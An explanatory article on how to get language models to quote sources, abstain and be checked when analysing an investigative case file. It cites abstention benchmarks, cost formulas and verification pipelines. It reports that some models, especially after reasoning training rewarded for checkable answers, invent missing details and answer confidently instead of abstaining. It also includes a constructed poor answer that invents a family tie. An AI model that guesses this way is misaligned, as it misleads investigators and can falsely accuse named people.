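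The larger problem may be evidence that the model never quotes. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) compared passages that models extracted from research papers with passages that people had marked as relevant. Mistral Small found 56 per cent of the relevant words in one configuration and 73 per cent in another. The second configuration also extracted more irrelevant text, and 34 per cent of the words it extracted were relevant, compared with 40 per cent for the first. If a model may draw conclusions only from its own quotations, anything it fails to quote is left out of the investigation. Someone therefore has to check the full file before relying on a conclusion that the evidence is missing.

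### A citation for every claim

Asking the model for a source after each claim targets fabrication by exposing claims that have no source. But this is only safe if the model has documents to cite. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for citations without giving them documents, they fabricated far more.

Even when given documents, a model can write a claim first and then cite whichever passage looks similar. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested this by planting four words in a passage otherwise unrelated to the claim. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the baseline model cited the planted passage for 9 to 15 per cent of claims. On a fourth set, with the same prompt and citation format, the rate was only 2.9 per cent. Three models trained to search did about as badly. A rate measured on one kind of document may therefore not apply to another.

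Results for accuracy vary even more. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) compared prompting models to cite while writing with prompting them to add citations afterwards. One method, which had the model reason step by step and cite as it wrote, scored 0.12 out of 1 for correct citations on one set of questions and 0.94 on another. For legal work, *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) warns that a model's citations are not enough to show that it reasoned from the sources it names.

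Citations in the user's prompt can also cause errors. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), attaching an invented citation to a true claim made all seven models more likely to deny the claim, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Legal claims were resistant to this effect, and results for false claims differed between model families. When a model is checking a draft, it therefore seems safer to give it the claim with the full passage than with a footnote.

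### Facts, inferences and evidence against the conclusion

Asking a model to label each statement as a fact, an inference or an unknown is meant to stop it from claiming more than the evidence supports. The model has to make a distinction that ordinary prose lets a writer avoid, and readers can see which sentences need the most attention. The OSINTion's *AI Tools in OSINT*, a practitioner's guide to open-source investigation, recommends treating patterns found by a model as "hypotheses, not findings" and letting it draft only from conclusions an investigator has already verified.

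The evidence for telling models to label facts and inferences is weaker than the evidence for allowing them to abstain. In the CtrlZ Society test, many models speculated about the group's location despite an instruction to separate facts from inferences. The test does not show how much more they would have speculated without that instruction.

How the labels are defined probably matters. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses four labels in a prompt for judging legal answers: fully supported, partially supported, unsupported and contradicted. The prompt restricts the judge to the supplied legal context and adds that "Topical overlap alone is not support". That rule would exclude Helen Pryce's email as proof that she awarded the contract.

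Asking for evidence against a conclusion is meant to prevent one-sided reports. In Sathyanathan and colleagues' experiment, one-sided requests made models more likely to support false claims, so asking for both sides should reduce that effect somewhat. The experiment did not test such a request, though, and a model told to produce counter-evidence might invent some. It is safer to ask only for counter-evidence that the model can quote from the file.

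### Drafting first and checking afterwards

Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, has the model check its own draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes its four steps. The model writes a draft, turns the important claims into questions, answers each question independently, and revises the draft to match the answers. Answering independently should help because a model that sees its own false sentence is likely to write more text that agrees with it.

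In the original method, the model answers these questions from memory, so it can confirm an error that it makes consistently. An investigator can avoid this by supplying the case file again and requiring each answer to quote it.

The wording of the check also makes a large difference. *When to Rethink* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using five direct checking prompts and three that made the model write and answer its own questions. Performance varied clearly when only the checking prompt changed. Adding more questions did not necessarily help, since each extra answer could introduce a new error. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that the phrasing of a user's question affects even the search step in retrieval-augmented generation. Any effect measured with a single wording, including Hintsanen's, may therefore change with another.

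Checking can also reduce accuracy. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) examined whether changing the prompt or the draft at answer time could replace training a model to verify itself. These changes consistently lowered the share of questions the models answered correctly, while trained verification kept it higher.

Once a check finds an unsupported claim, the model can delete it or rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared the two and had three other models judge the results. Deletion reduced the share of answers judged to contain hallucinations by 39, 26 and 4 percentage points, depending on the judge, while rewriting reduced it by 28, 21 and 2 points. But deletion also removed true information. For example, deleting a claim with an unsupported date also removed a supported detail. Deletion is probably still the better choice for an accusation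 against a named person, though an investigator may prefer a rewrite and a second check for a timeline.

### A prompt for the Aldermouth file

The prompt below is a constructed example that combines these instructions. The four documents would follow it, numbered D1 to D4 in the order of the original list.

> Question: Did Helen Pryce break Aldermouth Council's rules on conflicts of interest when she asked the accounts team to pay Tarn Freight?
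>
> 1. Use only documents D1 to D4. Add nothing from memory.
> 2. The question may contain a mistake. If it assumes anything the documents do not state, point that out.
> 3. Copy word for word every passage that bears on the question, including any that favours Helen Pryce. Give the document number.
> 4. List what someone would have to prove to answer "yes". Beside each item, put a quotation that proves it or write "Not in the file".
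> 5. Answer "yes" only if every item has a quotation, and "no" only if a quotation rules one out. Otherwise write "The file does not settle this" and name the records that could. That is a complete answer.
> 6. Then list the main claims, each with its document number. Label a claim STATED only if the passage states it. A passage on the same subject is not enough. If the claim is an allegation, name the person who made it. If documents disagree, give both accounts.
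> 7. Label any other claim INFERRED and give another explanation of the same evidence.
> 8. Do not treat two names as one person, or two people as relatives, unless a document states it.
> 9. Finish with the most innocent explanation that fits every quotation.

| Clause | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Only the documents | Keeps out remembered or invented details, such as a company secretary whom no document names. |
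| 2. Possible mistake | Adapts the caution from the medical tests. It names the problem to look for, so that the model does not doubt everything. |
| 3. Quotations first | Puts the exact words in front of the model and the reader. Asking for passages that favour Pryce makes a one-sided selection less likely. |
| 4. What a "yes" requires | Turns a vague judgement into a comparison that the model has to write out, because most models in the trade-secrets test failed to stop when the comparison was left to them. |
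| 5. When to answer | Gives the model a third option besides "yes" and "no", and asks for something useful in place of a bare refusal. |
| 6. Stated claims | Targets misgrounding and lost attributions. Reporting both accounts avoids a refusal when sources conflict. |
| 7. Inferences | Keeps possible leads in the answer without presenting them as facts. |
| 8. Names and relatives | Targets false merges and the invented family tie, the likeliest errors in this file. |
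| 9. Innocent explanation | Makes the model consider whether the same documents fit ordinary conduct. |

The experiments mostly tested these instructions one at a time, so the effects may not be additive when the instructions are combined. A long prompt also contains more that the model can overlook. An investigator who only needs a list of payments could leave out most of these instructions.

A poor answer might read as follows (constructed illustration):

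> Yes. Helen Pryce approved a payment of £48,200 to Tarn Freight Ltd, whose sole director is her brother, Martin Pryce (D1, D3). The payment reference confirms her personal interest (D3). The council had given the firm the work without inviting other bids (D4), in breach of its conflict-of-interest rules.

The document numbers, both names and the sum are genuine. But no document mentions a brother, and the email shows that Pryce asked for the payment, not that she had authority to approve it. The reference could be to either person named Pryce. The sentence about bids repeats Tate's allegation without attributing it to him, and the file does not contain the rules she supposedly broke.

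A better answer to the same question (also a constructed illustration):

> The question assumes that the council has rules on conflicts of interest, but the documents do not include any.
>
> Quotations:
> - D1: "Sole director: Martin Pryce."
> - D2, Helen Pryce: "Please pay the Tarn Freight invoice this week. I have checked it against the delivery notes."
> - D3: "Reference: INV 117 PRYCE."
> - D4: "Councillor Owen Tate said that the council gave Tarn Freight its haulage work without inviting other bids".
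>
> To answer "yes", someone would have to prove three things, none of which is in the file:
> - a rule that applied to her in June 2024
> - an interest in Tarn Freight that the rule covered
> - a failure to declare that interest
>
> The file does not settle this, but the council's rules from June 2024 and its register of interests could.
>
> - STATED: Helen Pryce asked the accounts team to pay the invoice (D2).
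> - STATED by Owen Tate: The council gave Tarn Freight the work without inviting other bids (D4). The council declined to comment.
> - INFERRED: Helen and Martin Pryce may be related, because they share a surname (D1, D2). They may also be unrelated.
>
> An innocent explanation is that a procurement officer checked an invoice and asked colleagues to pay it, as her job required.

This answer is about four times as long as the poor one and less satisfying to read, but the journalist learns from it which two records to request next.

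For the checking step, the journalist would open a new conversation, supply the four documents without the draft, and ask open questions that the model must answer with a quotation or "Not in the file". "What do the documents show about any relationship between Helen and Martin Pryce?" is better than "Is Martin Pryce her brother?", which suggests an answer. If the model replies "Not in the file", the journalist has to remove the word "brother" from the draft.

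## Getting a model to say that the evidence is missing

A model that is allowed to abstain can make two errors. One is an unsupported answer, such as naming Martin Pryce as Helen's brother when nothing supports it. The other is a needless abstention, where the model declines even though the answer is there. For example, the journalist might ask who directs Tarn Freight and be told "Not in the file" when the register entry gives the answer.

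Either error is easy to eliminate at the expense of the other, so a test of abstention has to measure both.

### When the right authority is missing

Demir's October 2026 test of court citations used 5,314 questions from CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from US court opinions. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct holding with an incorrect one, so the right answer was "none". One of these passages concerned a remedy that looked better only in hindsight. All six text-generating models chose the replacement, a holding about claims and remedies pursued too late.

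Demir also tested four decision models, and three of them correctly answered "none" to that question. Decision models are built on language models, but they return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026. The table compares both kinds of model. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures and includes wrong choices on questions that had a correct holding.

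| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right holding was there | Picked a wrong holding, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 20% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35% |
| *Text-generating models* | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 19% |
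| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48% |

Jev gave the fewest unsupported answers, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Its caution helped less than the first column suggests. When the right holding was on the list, Jev chose a wrong one more often than Gemini did, so it picked almost as many wrong holdings as Gemini over all the questions.

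The main advantage of a decision model is that its user can set how high the probability of "none" must be before the system abstains. When pplx-decider's threshold was set so that it abstained needlessly as often as Gemini, it recognised 57.7 per cent of the questions that had no right holding. Gemini recognised 62.2 per cent but cost about 55 times as much per question. When the thresholds were set to match the needless abstention rate of each of the other five text-generating models, pplx-decider and d1-ultra both recognised more of these questions than that model did.

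Asking an ordinary model for its confidence is less reliable. In a trial with 1,000 of the questions, GPT-6 Luna stated an average confidence of 91 per cent in the holdings it picked when none was right. Abstaining whenever its confidence was below 90 per cent removed many of these errors. But to find a threshold that works, an investigator would need questions with known answers, and could get those only from closed cases.

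The models were mostly small and cheap, and there was only one prompt of each kind. The test also covered only one way for an authority to be missing, whereas in practice the case may have been overruled, come from the wrong court or never have existed.

The models may also have been helped by remembering the cases from training. When Demir showed them only the citation, without the passage, Gemini still picked the right holding 74.4 per cent of the time. The models did not depend on memory, since replacing the case names and citations with fictitious ones lowered accuracy by at most 5.7 percentage points. They would not have this help with a private case file.

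### What each error costs

Accuracy counts both errors equally, although a wrong citation can reach a court while a needless abstention may cost a lawyer only a few minutes. Demir therefore scores a system by

cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

A review is needless when a question goes to a person even though the right holding was on the list. The factor k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review.

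Demir used this formula to assess an agreement gate, which accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gives the same one and otherwise sends the question to a person. On 3,720 of the questions, Gemini alone gave 18.4 per cent wrong citations and 3.0 per cent needless reviews. The gate cut wrong citations to 9.4 per cent but raised needless reviews to 12.7 per cent. The table gives the cost per hundred questions.

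| k | Gemini alone | Gemini with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 + 3.0 = 21.4 | 9.4 + 12.7 = 22.1 |
| 5 | 92.0 + 3.0 = 95.0 | 47.0 + 12.7 = 59.7 |
| 10 | 184.0 + 3.0 = 187.0 | 94.0 + 12.7 = 106.7 |

The two systems perform equally well when k is about 1.08, so the gate is worth having if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than a needless review. Nobody has measured k for legal research, and Demir calls these values illustrative. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the questions to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2 per cent or less.

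The gate works because the two models often make different mistakes. It also works with cheaper models. When pplx-decider gated GLM 5.3 Flash, 12.8 per cent of citations were wrong, a lower rate than with Gemini alone, at about a ninth of Gemini's cost.

The formula counts a review only if the right holding was on the list, but somebody also has to deal with the questions that the system was right to flag. Demir's figures imply that the gated system would return at least a third of all questions without an accepted holding, compared with 22 or 23 per cent for Gemini alone.

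For a single claim, these penalties lead to Kalai and colleagues' confidence threshold. The system should accept the claim only if the probability that the passage supports it is above k/(k + 1), where k is the penalty. The threshold is 50 per cent for k = 1, 83 per cent for k = 5 and 91 per cent for k = 10. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, and Demir cites research in which Jev's confidence could stay high even when it had received no relevant information.

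A needless abstention does little harm only if somebody follows it up. A compliance officer who asks whether a supplier's directors have convictions may read "Not in the file" as a clean result and approve the supplier. If the model missed a conviction on page 200, its abstention could do more harm than a false alarm, so k may be below 1 for this kind of screening.

### Reasoning and unanswerable questions

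Demir's text-generating models did little or no reasoning before they answered. Evidence from 2025 suggests that more reasoning makes the problem worse, even though it gives a model more opportunity to notice that something is missing.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others need newer information than the model has, are unclear about what the user wants, or lack a necessary detail. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing its weight. Any reply that avoided a definite answer counted as abstaining, even if it answered part of the question. A small model judged the replies and was right on 88 per cent of a sample that people had labelled.

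The models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average. When models abstained, they were usually right to do so.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics, where reasoning had made them more accurate on answerable questions. The researchers made problems unanswerable by removing everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing details and solved the problem with them. The models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still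 gave a definite answer.

Letting one of these models reason for longer, with limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy but either left abstention unchanged or reduced it. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is responsible. They tested Tülu 3, whose developers released models from successive phases of post-training. The early phases improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the last phase, which rewarded answers that software could check as correct, made it worse. Questions with missing details matter most when a model works from an incomplete case file, but abstention on those had already fallen sharply in the first phase. They suggest that the training examples contained too few such questions.

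*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six pairs of models, each a reasoning model and its ordinary version, and again found that the reasoning models were worse at abstaining. The reasoning models wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't.

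When an investigator adds documents to a file, a model may give a more confident answer without having any better support for it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* describes research by Joren and colleagues in which leading models became more confident as they received more material, even though it still did not contain what they needed. It also cites Yang and colleagues, who found that 41.1 per cent of the time, models assumed a missing detail without saying so and answered anyway.

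The two reasoning models in AbstentionBench are now old, and newer ones differ widely in how readily they abstain. In Semenov and Dorofeev's crime simulation, four GPT-6 models abstained whenever they were asked who had committed a crime, while two Claude models named innocent people.

### How often leading models guess in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test has 3,000 questions on subjects that include law, business and health, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining.

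The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one. A model that answered 98 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other two would have a rate of 100 per cent.

The table shows four leading models at high or maximum reasoning settings. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the test's results page, and those for the other three come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Where the company gave only some figures, the rest are calculated from its rounded numbers. The last column applies Kalai and colleagues' rule for a 90 per cent confidence threshold, under which a wrong answer loses nine points.

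| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score at nine points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 | about −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 4.6% | 11% | 54 | about 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2.1% | 4% | 46 | about 29 |

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and has the best net score. Argon has the lowest net score but ranks first when errors carry a large penalty, because it leaves about half of the questions without a full answer. An investigator looking for leads might choose Fable 5.2, while one drafting an accusation might prefer Argon. The last column is only a guide, because models may abstain more when the prompt states a large penalty, as those in Kalai and colleagues' test did.

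OpenAI's models also guess often. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50 per cent, the same as Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but does not give its hallucination rate.

A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. The third-lowest rate, 8 per cent, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

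Newer models are more accurate, but they do not always guess less often. On the previous version of the test, Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 65.4 per cent for Fable 5. But its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6 per cent compared with 63.6, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the two changes cancelled out in the net score. Carbon was ten percentage points more accurate than Argon but also had a higher hallucination rate.

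Figures from the two versions of the test are not comparable. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's hallucination rate at 15 per cent. A month later the figure was 4 per cent. In between, the company removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones and corrected others (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The test measures what models remember, so it cannot show how often they would misread a case file or overlook something in it. Harvey LAB-AA, another of the company's tests, is closer to investigative work. Models complete legal tasks from source documents, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

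### Training a model to abstain

The most direct way to train a model to abstain is to reward it for saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" c points. The model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above c.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained with values of c from 0.2 to 0.8. A sentence about risk in the prompt indicates which value applies, so a user can make the model more or less cautious without retraining it. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, as in the example, c = 0.8 corresponds to k = 4. Anyone who considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a needless review would need a threshold of 0.91, which is above the training range.

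Other methods train a model to ask for the missing information as well as abstain, which is more useful than only declining. *EARS* (2026) describes Abstain-R1, which does this with reinforcement learning. In the Aldermouth case, such a model might ask for the council's register of interests. The 2026 comparison of reasoning models also reports that rewarding efficient reasoning improves abstention.

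A small training experiment in Demir's study shows how the two errors trade off. Demir trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 10,000 further questions. He trained one to match Jev's probabilities, without giving it the right answers, and the other on the right answers.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right holding was there | Right overall |
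|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 21.8% | 58.1% | 43.6% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 31.2% | 24.6% | 63.8% |
| Trained on the right answers | 38.1% | 7.2% | 74.9% |

Before training, Qwen gave fewer unsupported answers than any model in the main test, but only because it answered "none" to most questions. Both kinds of training increased unsupported answers but made the model much more useful. The version trained on the right answers ended up close to Gemini 3.8 Flash on both errors.

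Training also cut the average gap between Qwen's probabilities and its actual accuracy from about 50 percentage points to about 2.5 in both trained versions. The training took about 90 minutes on one workstation processor, so a law firm or newsroom that cannot send confidential files to an outside company could run such a model itself. But a model trained this way inherits the teacher model's mistakes, so Demir advises firms to test it on their own work first.

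It may be easy to change how often a model abstains. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. Getting a model to abstain on the right questions is harder, because one that becomes more cautious about everything will also decline to answer questions it could answer, such as who directs Tarn Freight. If reasoning models already detect that a problem is unsolvable, training may only have to teach them to act on that signal. But any such signal applies to problems like those the researchers tested, and a model might have no comparable signal when evidence of a family tie is missing.

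Many methods also base abstention on the model's own uncertainty or on agreement between models. *Twin Worlds* (2026) objects that these methods largely ignore how the supplied evidence affects the answer. It proposes testing whether the model's output is consistent with the relations in the documents. A simple test of this kind would change Martin Pryce's surname to Shaw throughout the Aldermouth file and ask the model again how he is related to Helen. No document states a relationship in either version, so the model should abstain both times. If it calls him her brother only when they share a surname, it has no other evidence for that answer.

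## Automatic checks on names, quotations and claims

Better prompts and training reduce unsupported claims but do not eliminate them, so the draft still needs checking. Software can do much of this in a fixed order. It splits the draft into claims, matches each quotation to its source, looks up each person and organisation in a register, and tests whether the cited passage supports each claim. A person then reviews anything that fails. Matching a quotation is a plain text search, but testing support takes judgement, and a language model can get it wrong.

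### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a draft about the Aldermouth payments contains this sentence (a constructed example). As before, D2 is Helen Pryce's email and D3 is the payment record.

> Helen Pryce asked the accounts team to "pay the Tarn Freight invoice this week" (D2), fast-tracking £48,200 to her brother's company (D3).

The sentence contains four claims. The software has to write each one out in full, because nobody can check "her brother's company" without knowing who "her" refers to.

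| Claim | Quotation | Names | Does the cited passage support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Pryce asked the accounts team to pay the invoice. | Exact match | Found | Yes |
| The council paid Tarn Freight £48,200. | None | Found | Yes |
| Helen Pryce fast-tracked the payment. | Exact match | Found | No. D2 does not show how quickly the council normally pays. |
| Tarn Freight belongs to Helen Pryce's brother. | None | Company found, brother not named | No. D3 contains only a surname. |

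The first and third claims rely on the same quotation, which is exact. It proves Pryce wanted the council to pay that week. "Fast-tracking" means she caused the payment to go through faster than usual, and the email contains nothing about that. A checker that only checked that quotations were exact would pass both claims.

The software would send the last two claims to the journalist and keep the first two. Without the split, it would have to pass or reject the whole sentence. But splitting can create errors. If the software splits "Tate said that the council invited no other bids" after "that", it turns an allegation into a statement of fact before the checking starts.

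### Matching quotations and names

Zhang, Gao and Shiao (2026), in *FIRME*, tested separate checks on links that language models had extracted from two sets of transcripts. One set came from calls with investors at the asset manager Vanguard, where the researchers work, and the other from large US companies' earnings calls. They checked whether the quoted evidence was in the transcript, whether the name or topic was in that quotation, and whether the model had matched it to the right standard name, such as "Municipal Bonds" for "Muni Bond". This matching is called normalisation.

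They published a combined failure rate for the quotation and name checks and a separate one for normalisation.

| Transcripts | Model | Quotation or name not found | Wrong standard name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor calls | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Investor calls | GPT-5.4-mini | 6.6% | 7.7% |
| Earnings calls | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Earnings calls | GPT-5.4-mini | 5.9% | 22.2% |

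On the earnings calls, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Opus on quotations and names but much worse on normalisation. A link can pass the check on quotations and names but fail the one on normalisation, or the reverse, because they examine different steps. "Reference: INV 117 PRYCE" is an exact quotation and contains the name, but a model that matches "PRYCE" to Helen may have picked the wrong person. A model could also invent the quotation "M. Pryce signed the invoice" and correctly match "M. Pryce" to Martin.

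Zhang and colleagues point out that neither rate measures whether the quotation supports the relation or whether the relation is in the right direction. The reversed triple (Tarn Freight Ltd, paid, Aldermouth Council) could therefore pass all these checks.

FIRME keeps a register of standard names and their known variants. It looks for an exact match first and uses a language model to compare names only if that fails. In an audit by human annotators, exact matching of the original wording found only 15 to 22 per cent of the links that had appeared before, although all its matches were right. The full system found 69 to 89 per cent, and 86 to 98 per cent of its matches were right. When the system makes a wrong match, it stores it as a known variant and sends later mentions to the same wrong entry.

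Most of these names were financial products and topics. With people, even an exact match can be wrong because two people can share a name, as the council's procurement officer and the parish clerk, both called Helen Pryce, do. A register check on people therefore also needs a detail such as a date of birth or an employer.

### Testing whether a passage supports a claim

A passage entails a claim if a reader who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. An entailment checker takes a passage and a claim and returns one of three labels: supported, refuted or not found. The checker can be a small model trained for this task or a general language model instructed to do it.

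Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven general models on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's Court of Appeals. Each model received the full decision with the claim. The decisions supported a quarter of the claims and refuted half, and the rest added something the decision did not contain. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled 97 per cent of the claims correctly, while the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, got 81 per cent right. Gemini had also extracted the claims by real lawyers that served as examples for the test, which may have helped it.

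The models wrongly labelled 4.3 per cent of the refuted claims as supported, but 15.4 per cent of the claims that were not in the decision. The table shows how often the seven models chose the right label, on average.

| How the researchers made the claim false or unsupported | Right label |
|---|---|
| Changed a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | 97% |
| Reversed the outcome | 96% |
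| Swapped a name for another in the same decision | 91% |
| Attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse | 86% |
| Added a plausible detail | 81% |
| Described an argument that the court never discussed | 80% |
| Added a case that the court never cited | 72% |

A checker can refute a claim by finding one passage that conflicts with it. To show that support is missing, it has to go through the whole document, and it can mistake what it learned in training for support in the text. In one example, the decision identified the offence only by its section of New York's traffic law. The claim described the offence as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", which is what that section covers, and most models accepted it. Demir and Canbaz counted this as an error because the words were not in the decision. Many lawyers would accept the claim too, so some of the 15.4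 per cent is open to dispute.

The same habit would be more harmful with the Aldermouth file. Many councils require staff to declare a relative's business interests, so a checker might accept a claim that Aldermouth does too, even though the file contains no such rule.

### Comparing graphs

Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, describe a checker that turns the source, the question and the answer into graphs of entities and relations. It then calculates two scores:

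entity grounding = entities in the answer that also appear in the source or question / all entities in the answer

relation preservation = relations in the answer that also appear in the source or question / all relations in the answer

The overall score is a weighted average, typically with weights of about 0.7 for entity grounding and 0.3 for relation preservation. Take the answer "Helen Pryce is the sister of Martin Pryce, the director of Tarn Freight". All three entities are in the file, so entity grounding is 1. Of the two relations, only the directorship is in the file, so relation preservation is 0.5. The overall score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, which is high even though the family tie is invented. Reviewing every unmatched relation, which HalluGraph lists, is safer than relying on the average.

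In a test on 1,100 questions about leases and court opinions, the system scored a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one 94 per cent of the time for leases and 84 per cent for opinions. Guessing would give 50 per cent. An entailment checker did so 92 and 69 per cent of the time, and a measure of similar wording 60 and 54 per cent.

But the researchers had made many of the false answers by swapping one name for another, which favours a check on names. Entity grounding alone reached 87 per cent, while relation preservation, the part that would have to catch an invented link, reached only 65 per cent alone. The method also needs long texts. It did worse than guessing on a set of short answers, because most of them produced an empty or almost empty graph. In long contracts, the extractor sometimes missed names in complicated clauses.

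Counting the question as a source is also risky. If the journalist asks "When did Helen Pryce's brother join Tarn Freight?", the false relation in the question can enter the reference graph, and the check would then pass an answer that repeats it. For investigative work, the reference graph should come from the documents alone.

### Asking the same question several times

Some checks need no source at all. They ask the model the same question repeatedly and treat disagreement among its answers as a warning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They then measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. A simple version of the formula is

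semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model answers ten times how Helen and Martin Pryce are related. If five answers are "siblings", three "married" and two "unrelated", the entropy is about 1.5, and the software should flag the answer. If all ten are "siblings", the entropy is zero.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 69 per cent when entropy measured only differences in wording. The grouping can fail when answers differ only in detail. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and wrongly flagged the answer.

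A profile of a person contains many facts, so the researchers first split it into claims. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each one three more times. They tested this method on 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 people with a Wikipedia page but little other biographical information online. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

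Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. This is a serious limit in the case of the Pryces, because a model could call them "siblings" every time just because they share a surname. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that for about 12 per cent of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on one set of questions, the model gave identical output in all ten attempts. Training models to vary their wording made the method somewhat better at catching errors.

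Rewording the question can expose more errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that become right under an equivalent wording from those that recur however the user asks. (It calls the recurring ones "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary.) Only a comparison with outside evidence can catch the recurring errors.

### When two models share a mistake

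A second model can also check the first model's output. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, extracted triples from a textbook with one model and had two models from other families judge each triple. They rejected 1,843 triples and kept the 6,157 that both models accepted. These counts alone don't show how many of the accepted triples were false.

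Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the second accepts 5 per cent. If their errors were independent, ρ would be zero and 0.5 per cent of false claims would be accepted by both models. At a correlation of 0.25, about the level that the researchers measured in models' answers, the share would be 2.1 per cent. The maximum is 5 per cent, which occurs when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

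In tests on 15 open-weight models, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The tests used pairs of opposite claims, so half the claims were false, a far higher share than in most drafts.

Choosing models from different families helped little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors instead of its answers. With one kind of probe, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. With another kind, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Across individual pairs it ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the checker's accuracy matters more than whether it comes from another company.

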